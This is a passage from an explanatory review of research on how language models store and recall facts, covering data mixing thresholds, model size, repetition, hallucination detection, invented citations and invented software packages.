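All the training text in these experiments consists of biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mix in which only an eighth of the text described the people whose facts the model was meant to learn. The rest, which they call junk, described 100 million other people, who each appeared at most once or twice on average.

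| Training text | Exposures of each useful person | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| With junk | 100 | 20 times lower |
| With junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| With junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| With junk, useful biographies marked | 100 | 2 times lower |
| With junk, useful biographies marked | 300 | The same |

Even showing the models each useful biography ten times as often didn't fully make up for the junk in the training data. Starting each useful biography with a special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article, helped the models learn more from the text that followed, even though they were never told what the token meant. Junk did no harm when it was repeated text about only 1,000 people.

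A likely reason is that learning about new people damages what a model has stored about others. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they continued training on new people only, a model lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Junk data about 100 million people keeps introducing new names, whereas a model soon learns the facts about 1,000 people and then changes little.

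Ordinary web text can also crowd out facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and trained models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. The share of biographies had a threshold:

| Parameters | People | Share of biographies in the text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Almost none |
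| 70 million | 320,000 | Above 30% | Rises steadily with the share |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | Almost none |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | 80% |

Model size also had a threshold. At a fixed share, models below it recalled almost nothing, while models above it recalled more than 60% of the facts. A larger share lowered the threshold.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until each person had appeared about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing, although Allen-Zhu and Li's models had filled their capacity after 1,000 exposures. The model had enough capacity for all 320,000 biographies. If they hold about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they would take some 18 million bits, and the model could store 140 million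 at two bits per parameter. So a large number of exposures isn't enough if they make up too small a share of the training data.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how much each stored bit lowers the average loss. A bit about a person helps only when that person comes up, so its value is proportional to the person's frequency. A bit spent on patterns in web text may help more often, but its value falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. Once this value drops below the frequency of the facts, storing the facts lowers the loss more. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as 1/M^α, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

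f ∝ 1/M^(1+α)

To test the formula, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies that together made up 1% of the text and appeared at widely varying frequencies. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.28, so the predicted exponent was 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, which means that a model ten times as large could learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare.

The theory also suggests that removing some of the facts can improve recall. With 1.28 million people, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing, even when biographies made up 30% of the text. When the researchers kept only about 56% of the people, so that each appeared more often, accuracy rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero.

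### Which features a model keeps

The same competition can determine whether a model learns a whole task. Huang and colleagues analysed it in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model learns a mixture of tasks, each of which involves predicting numbers from an input. A feature is one direction in the input that helps with a task, and its strength is the amount by which it reduces the loss on that task. A model of width N can represent only N features.

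If a task has frequency π and one of its features has strength λ, the feature's utility is

u = π × λ

In this model, the average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features the model leaves out. A model of width N therefore reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%. In both tasks, the first feature has strength 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and the jth 1/j². The two tasks are equally difficult and share no features.

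| Rank | Task | Feature of that task | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | First | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common | Second | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common | Third | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common | Fourth | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare | First | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common | Fifth | 0.040 | 0.038 |

A model of width 4 keeps four features of the common task and none of the rare one. At width 5, the model adds the rare task's most important feature, which removes 61% of the loss on that task. The rare task's second feature is the tenth to be added, so the next four units of width all go to the common task. More training examples in the same proportions don't change this order.

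Going from width 4 to width 5 lowers the average loss by only 0.05, from about 0.29 to 0.24, but all of the improvement is on the rare task. The model of width 4 would also keep the rare task's first feature if that task's share of the data rose from 5% to 6%, because the feature's utility would then be 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth feature.

A complex task needs a wider model than a simple task that comes up equally often, because its signal is spread over many weak features. Huang and colleagues trained models on 32 tasks and found that the losses on individual tasks closely matched the predictions. Training for ten times as long did not improve the results. When they also varied complexity, some features of the rarest tasks ranked above minor features of more common tasks.

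### Keeping a rare task between appearances

The ranking gives the best solution for each width, but a model still has to reach it through training. A rare task may not come up for hundreds of steps, and in the meantime the common tasks keep changing the parameters. Each example produces a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the loss on it. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on the total gradient G from the common tasks:

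‖G‖ ≤ 2√(μ × δ)

Here μ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and δ is the sum of the utilities of the common features that the model hasn't learned. In the example, a model that has learned the first four common features has a δ of 0.21, which gives a limit of 0.89. For a model wide enough to learn the first hundred, the limit is 0.19. A wide model has little left to learn about common tasks, so they barely disturb what it has learned about rare ones.

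In a narrow model, the common tasks overwrite the rare one. At width 4, the model may learn the rare feature after a batch of rare examples, but the common task's fourth feature has a higher utility and eventually replaces it. Huang and colleagues calculate how fast this happens in a model with a single feature that two tasks compete for. With a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred updates from the common task reduce a small gain on the rare task to about 13% of its original size.

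To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models improved on the task after each of these batches but lost almost all of the improvement before the next one. Wide models kept enough of the improvement to build on it in later batches.

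Huang and colleagues also tested their explanation in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Besides the modular addition that only the larger models grokked, they inserted a comparison task into up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens and trained the models to predict whether the first of two tokens stood for the smaller number. They used half of the 10,000 pairs for training and the rest for testing, and varied the task's frequency from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare, and they also did well on new pairs.

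Gaps between examples mattered here too. One example in every batch led to a lower loss than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, despite the same total. Huang and colleagues also examined the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured whether ordinary text pushed them along the direction that mattered for the task. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction, the overlap averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and fluctuated widely. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it was practically zero. This is consistent with interference causing the small language models to fail, but doesn't prove it. Huang and colleagues note that larger models may also learn more from each example or represent more complex solutions.

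These results seem to contradict Barron and White, whose smallest model was the only one to solve new arithmetic problems. But that model was trained only on arithmetic, and it failed too when it had to learn capital cities at the same time. Zucchet and colleagues, whose models learned only biographies, found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. Large models are most likely to have an advantage on rare material when other material competes with it.

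Forgetting between exposures can also be useful. In the Hubble experiments, models memorised less when trained on the larger dataset, where a passage with 256 copies appears about 0.5 times per billion tokens, compared with 2.6 times in the smaller one. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data, such as personal details, with more text, and placing it early in training so that the model has time to forget it. Dilution is a drawback for rare facts that a model should learn.

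### From invented people to natural text

Natural text is unlikely to show such sharp thresholds. Invented biographies all have the same format, and in Gu and colleagues' main experiments every person appeared equally often, so a model crossed the threshold for all of them at about the same point. Wikipedia mixes simple facts with scientific theories, and some of its subjects appear far more often than others. Gu and colleagues expect each piece of knowledge to have its own threshold, which would make the total amount learned grow more smoothly.

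The experiments that revealed the thresholds also used an unusually high proportion of biographies, at least a tenth of the text. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a recent open model. OLMo 2 may still learn what is in Wikipedia, because many of the same facts also appear on other websites. The relevant quantity is how often a fact appears across the whole training set, which is hard to measure outside these experiments.

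Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data was probably harder to distinguish from useful data than most real junk is. It had the same form as the useful biographies, so a model could not tell them apart without the marker. A page of product serial numbers looks nothing like an encyclopedia article, so a model may be able to distinguish the two without a label. Naming the source could therefore help less with real web pages.

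The invented biographies also simplify reality by making attributes independent. Real names hint at nationality and birthplace, which reduces how much a model has to store but also gives it a shortcut, as experiments with planted surname links show. The OLMo tasks used arbitrary tokens in a fixed format, and Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or very long training runs.

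Gu and colleagues found similar effects with real people. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture of general text and Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. Keeping only half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding short summaries, each with a name, birth date and occupation, worked even better. When the summaries were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts, although biographies made up the same share of the text.

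They also tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 14,000 questions about subjects in Wikidata. They used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data, then looked for the popularity above which a model answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as a power of model size, as the theory predicts, but at a different rate in each family. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and the families differ in architecture and data, so a developer can't use the rates measured on invented people to work out how large a model must be to know a particular real fact.

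## A knowledge graph: how much compute it takes to get known facts right

If researchers train a model on a database instead of ordinary text, they know exactly how often it has seen each real fact. Hron, Culp and colleagues did this with Google's Knowledge Graph in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Queen, member, Brian May).

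The researchers turned each triple into a short string and trained language models to predict these strings. They gave a model a subject and a relation and had it generate the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training set didn't contain that object with the given subject and relation, so a program could check every answer by looking it up.

When a model trained on ordinary text gets a fact wrong, it may never have seen the fact, may have seen it without storing it, or may have learned a false statement. To isolate the second case, Hron and colleagues concentrated on facts in the training set, where the right answer appears word for word and no wrong answer does. The bound from single mentions instead concerns facts that are missing from the data.

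The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the table that represents the tokens. Each triple appeared once per epoch.

| Share of the data | Triples | Epochs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100, 200 |
| 10% | 65 million | 1, 2, 10, 20 |
| 100% | 558 million | 1, 2 |

The longest run on each dataset took the same number of training steps. For a given model, the same compute was therefore enough to train on 6.5 million facts 200 times each or on 558 million facts twice each.

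### More facts, more errors

On a fixed dataset, larger models and longer training produced fewer errors. Models needed at least 20 epochs to come close to the lowest error rate for their size. After the longest training on the smallest dataset, the largest model still got about 5% of its answers wrong.

At a fixed model size and number of epochs, more data raised the error rate. For ordinary text, the scaling law predicts the opposite, because additional text repeats facts and patterns that the model can use elsewhere. But most triples do little to help predict any other triple, so ten times as many triples mean nearly ten times as much to store. A model with a higher error rate can still have learned more facts. A model wrong on 5% of 6.5 million facts gets 6.2 million right, while one wrong on half of 65 million would get more than 32 million right.

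Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the remaining 5% error rate. At two bits per parameter, the largest model could store about 500 bits for each fact in the smallest dataset, far more than a name or a date needs. Many of the errors came from random sampling. Hron and colleagues had set the temperature to 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the error rate fell to about 1.5%.

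Many questions have several right answers, and a lower temperature can make the model keep repeating one of them. A model that names Brian May every time someone asks for a member of Queen is never wrong, but it leaves out the other three. When the researchers asked for 16 answers to each question, lower temperatures gave fewer wrong answers but also covered fewer of the right ones.

### Ten times the usual size

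Hron and colleagues report that an error rate of 5% or less required a model about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size for its training tokens. The factor varies by run, and ten doesn't describe the longest one. About 20 triples fit into 256 tokens, so the smallest dataset has some 83 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for that dataset would have 83 million parameters for 20 epochs and 830 million for 200. The largest model was 19 times the 20-epoch size but only twice the 200-epoch size.

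Even so, training the largest model for 200 epochs took a lot of compute, about 25 trillion operations per fact by the formula 6 × N × D. The compute-optimal ratio only minimises the average loss, which doesn't require a model to store every fact.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found a similar need for repetition. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters, mainly on a table of real companies, though the trillion-parameter estimate in the previous section came from separate experiments with Wikidata facts. Models trained for fewer than about 35 epochs could memorise almost no facts accurately. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Models needed less capacity for closely related fields, such as a company's type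 and its type code. The kinds of facts that models memorised more easily were also the kinds they guessed better for new companies. The researchers attribute both effects to a stronger correlation between input and output.

### Facts seen and facts held out

Hron and colleagues also tested their models on 19,311 triples kept out of training. They split the data by subject, so a model couldn't work out a held-out age from a birth date it had seen. No model got its error rate on these triples below 50%, since many concerned things like birth dates and the names of album tracks.

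With more epochs, errors on the held-out facts fell and then rose, while errors on the training facts generally kept falling. Held-out errors rose more steeply at a temperature of 0. Training a model for the 20 or more epochs it needed to recall its training facts could therefore make it worse at guessing new ones.

### How often text is worth repeating

Research on training with limited data asks how many times a developer should reuse the same text. Early results seemed to conflict. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) showed that repeating part of the data can harm a model, whereas *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that a few epochs over the whole dataset were almost as good as fresh text. The 2023 paper converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

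effective tokens = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and k is a constant fitted to training runs. If k is 15, training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and forty epochs are equivalent to 14.9 times as much. More repetition can't raise this above 16 times.

Under this formula, extra epochs may become useless but never harmful. In practice the loss on new text can rise, as it did in a model trained for 44 epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty to the ordinary scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is

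P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repetition, and it grows faster when the model is large or the dataset is small. To test a more detailed version, they trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and the same compute. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

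| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scaling law | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 law | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most recent estimates, based on direct comparisons of repeated training with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five epochs when a model processed 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating one part of the data several times before moving on to the next was worse than spreading the repeats out.

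These limits are mostly well below the 20 or more epochs that the knowledge graph required. The studies of limited data measure loss on new text, which is more like testing on the held-out facts than on the training facts. Ordinary text also mentions many facts several times per epoch, so those facts need fewer epochs than a triple does.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Developers can make repetition less harmful by changing how they train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The larger models needed a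 weight decay about 30 times the usual strength. The tuned models trained for 16 epochs at the two smaller sizes and 8 at the two larger ones.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and combined their predictions, a method called ensembling. The standard method reached a loss of 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a single model with tuned weight decay could approach 3.43 as its size increased, and that an ensemble could approach 3.17 as both the number and size of its members increased. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match that ensemble, and 3.75 times as much to match an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

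Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their repetition penalty by about 70%, but raised the loss when models saw the data only once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. The type of model also matters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that repeating a billion tokens for 96 epochs did little harm to models that generate text by diffusion.

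Less overfitting could also mean poorer recall of individual facts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay narrowed the gap between a model's loss on training data and its loss on new data. It also cites earlier work in which weight decay made models forget individual test questions they had seen in training. Kim and colleagues measured loss on new text and scores on general benchmarks, so we can't tell from their results whether a strongly regularised model would remember more or fewer rare facts.

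### Facts that current models store but can't recall

Large commercial models have stored most facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

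Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four, including two that reversed the question. Hron and colleagues always tested facts in the exact form used in training, so their 5% is closer to a failure to store a fact than a failure to recall it.

Developers can also leave rare facts to a search engine, which Hron and colleagues suggested as a cheaper alternative to larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes this approach. The model's developers compared its answers with and without search to find gaps in its knowledge. More than 60% of the web pages they used in this comparison were missing from the training data. Filters had removed some of them, and more compute can't help a model learn a fact that its developers have filtered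 out.

### Detecting the errors that remain

Hron and colleagues also tried to detect errors automatically. They had each language model answer every question in its training set five times, then trained a detector on most of the answers and tested it on others. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all parameters retrained to judge whether a complete triple was right.

They scored the detectors by precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). A stricter detector usually has higher precision and lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC-PR, summarises this trade-off in one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Among detectors of the same size, those for larger language models had a lower AUC-PR.

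Detectors may have scored lower on larger models only because those models made fewer errors, so the lower scores don't prove that the errors are harder to recognise. AUC-PR depends on how common errors are, although Hron and colleagues state that it doesn't. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that a detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of errors, so 0.5 if half the answers are wrong and 0.05 if 5% are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong and 50 right answers, for a precision of 89%. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong and 95 right answers, and precision drops to 30%. Whatever the cause of the lower scores, users would still have a problem, because most of the warnings would be false alarms.

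A fairer comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Random guessing scores 50%, no matter how common errors are. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), a detector scored 82.0% on science questions answered by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 89.7% on one with 14 billion. It scored only 75.0% on a Llama model with 70 billion, so size isn't the only factor. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no measurable signal of hallucination inside three small models, and reports that one appears between about 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) used a different measure, AUC-PR, and found little difference between models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. These tests don't separate facts that a model saw in training from facts it never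 saw, so they don't directly contradict the knowledge-graph result.

Errors on facts from the training data may still become harder for a model to catch as it learns more. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to judge whether a suggested answer was correct before they learned to produce the answer themselves. With more training, the advantage of checking over recall usually shrank as both abilities approached their limits.

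## Scholarly references: real and invented citations from 38 models

Hron and colleagues built their own training set, so they knew how often their models had seen each fact. For most released models, outsiders have to estimate this. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models' accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues combined frequency and model size in a single formula in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026).

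Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. References suit this test because a program can check each part, and because a model can't derive a paper's journal or year from a general rule. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The researchers used these counts as a proxy for how often a topic appears in training data.

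An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared it with the closest match. The title and the identifier (a code such as a DOI) each counted for 25% of the score, the authors for 20%, and the year and the journal or publisher for 15% each. A correct field scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 or 0.75, one that the service could not confirm 0, and one that contradicted the record −1. Missing fields didn't count, and the total could not fall below zero. Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and journal for a real paper but the wrong year, and leaves out the identifier. The score is

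(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

A language model then judged how relevant the paper was. A partly relevant paper kept half its score and an irrelevant one got zero, so the paper in this example would score 0.30 if it were only partly relevant.

### A formula for recall

Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

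quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1.2 million works | Works needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.26 | 240 million |
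| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.58 | 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 | 780 |

No topic in the study had close to 240 million works, so the formula predicts that a typical 8-billion-parameter model will do badly on all of them. A topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large for the same score. Making a large model larger raises its score more on small topics than on big ones, because its scores on big topics are already close to the maximum. If the formula still held at ten times 405 billion parameters, the score would rise by 0.31 for the topic with 1,000 works but by only 0.14 for the one with 1.2 million.

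Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variance in scores across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and topic size for another 18%. Some of the remaining 40% clearly comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although they have the same number of parameters. Even within the Llama family, two models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45.

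Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help either. It raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.29 to 0.21. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning recovered about half of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The results may differ because the smaller Qwen models had not stored most of these references.

### Signal and noise

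The formula is based on an idea called superposition. A model has to represent far more facts than it has separate directions to put them in, so the directions overlap. When the model looks up one paper, it also picks up traces of others. If the directions are random and there are d dimensions, two facts typically overlap by about 1/√d. The model can recall a paper if its signal is stronger than this noise:

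signal > 1/√d

A paper that appears more often in training has a stronger signal, and a larger model has more dimensions and so less noise.

Suppose the most frequently mentioned paper has a signal of 1 and the signals of the others fall with their rank k as 1/k^1.23. Smith and colleagues measured this exponent for the frequencies of scholarly concepts, and the example assumes that signal is proportional to frequency. With 10,000 dimensions, the noise is 0.01 and the model can recall the top 42 papers. With 100,000 dimensions, the noise falls to about 0.003 and the model can recall the top 108, which adds 66 rarer papers.

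If signal and noise both follow power laws, taking logarithms turns their ratio into a sum, like the one inside the formula's brackets. The S-shaped curve is a practical choice to keep scores between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues say that the theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove it, and that their data can't test its assumptions separately. Other theories also predict that larger models learn rarer facts. In the feature-utility model of Huang and colleagues, for example, a narrow model omits rare features instead of storing them too faintly.

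Some evidence suggests that the noise comes from total capacity. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and they followed roughly the same trend as the others when Smith and colleagues counted all their parameters. But there are large exceptions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, which scored 0.14, less than half the score of Llama 3.1 8B.

### From templates to real papers

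Models at the bottom of the curve fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in its references on all 24 topics. These models had learned what a reference looks like and which names are common, but very little about particular papers. This resembles the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed, where models had learned which answers were possible but not which person each answer belonged to.

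In the middle of the curve, models increasingly recall real papers but still get details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B version and 72% from the 405B version. The share it couldn't verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The rest were mostly real papers with an error, such as a wrong year, or cases that needed a human to decide.

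Further gains should be small for the highest-scoring models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, which had looked like a ceiling.

Smith and colleagues also looked at how often other works had cited the papers that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version and 589 for a variant with additional training. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size cut the median by a little more than half. The theory predicts this if papers with many citations also appear more often in training text. This test is also more direct than the comparison of topics because it concerns the frequency of individual papers.

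### The rarest topic

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the largest model used to fit the formula had 405 billion parameters.

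The contrast between the two topics also exaggerates the role of frequency for this model. The score of 0.43 comes from one list of ten references, and across all 24 topics DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with topic size (0.02). Smith and colleagues say this is because most of its references were right whatever the topic. For the typical model in the study, the correlation was 0.55.

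### How far to trust the formula

The study is observational. Newer models often differ from older ones in both size and training data, so some of the effect of size in the formula may come from better data. The experiments with invented biographies varied size and frequency separately and also found that larger models learned rarer facts. This supports a causal role for both but doesn't confirm the particular numbers.

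The number of works on a topic is a rough stand-in for how often a model has seen a given paper. According to the formula, a model ten times as large does equally well on topics with about 1/1,600 as many works. Gu and colleagues controlled the frequency of each fact in their experiments and found that a model ten times as large could learn facts only about 14 times as rare. The two results may be compatible, because a field with 1,600 times as many works also has many more papers to mention, so those works don't mention each paper 1,600 times as often.

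Big topics also give a model more papers to choose from. For "Health", it can list the ten papers it can cite most accurately out of millions. It has far fewer options for rural school dropout, and a real paper about dropout in general may lose half its score for relevance. Some of the apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from having more papers to choose from.

The prompt required ten references with no comments, so a model that could recall only four papers had no permitted way to indicate this. The scores measure how much models recall when they must answer, but not whether they can distinguish real references from invented ones. All the topics were in English, and results for dates, quantities or everyday facts may follow a different curve.

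Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other authors checked the service against human ratings of 288 references, leaving out Smith's own ratings. It agreed with the human ratings 94% of the time. Every disagreement was over a real paper that it had failed to confirm, so its errors are more likely to have lowered the scores than raised them.

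### Impossible requests and invented packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models notice when there is no right answer. They gave 17 open models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some were impossible in theory, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of any length. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a JavaScript package (ready-made code that developers install) called "express-fastrouter".

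A language model judged the responses. It counted code based on something impossible or non-existent as a hallucination, even if the response included a warning. Its verdicts agreed with human labels in 94% of a sample of 138. The models hallucinated in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. They were rarely overcautious, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547 matching requests that could be fulfilled.

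| Parameters | Models | Hallucinations on theoretically impossible requests | On plausible things that don't exist | On JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but still made up details for most of the non-existent packages. This is probably because many impossibilities follow from general results that textbooks explain repeatedly. A model that has learned why exact counting needs memory can apply this to a request it has never seen. But it can't infer from a general rule that no package is called express-fastrouter. It would have to know nearly every package that exists, and even then, somebody could have published a new one after its training data ended.

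Models usually rejected misspelled names of real packages, accepting them only 14% of the time, but they accepted correctly spelled names of nonexistent JavaScript packages 94% of the time. Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap.

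The table overstates the effect of size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, while the five largest are from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran all models up to 32 billion parameters with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, which may have made them worse, and ran the larger ones at full precision. gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B are a better comparison because they share a family and training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). Much of the improvement from 84% to 32% could therefore come from better training rather than more parameters.

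Larger models were not always more reliable in other families either. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on 53% of requests, including all 22 that named non-existent JavaScript or Rust packages. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 32B hallucinated on 37% of requests. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 23%, but in 28 of 361 cases it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer.

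Invented packages are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to make up. About two thirds of hallucinations came without any warning. In another 19%, the response included the code despite warning that something might not exist or might be impossible, so not all of these errors come from failing to detect a problem. Checking each package against the official registry would catch invented names from models of any size. It would miss the 43% of hallucinations in which the code uses only real packages and would run, but doesn't work as described.

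### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can give fewer false answers either by knowing more or by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test that measures both in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Most tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out, but the net score on this one is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

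The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its accuracy figure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25% (10 of 40), although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

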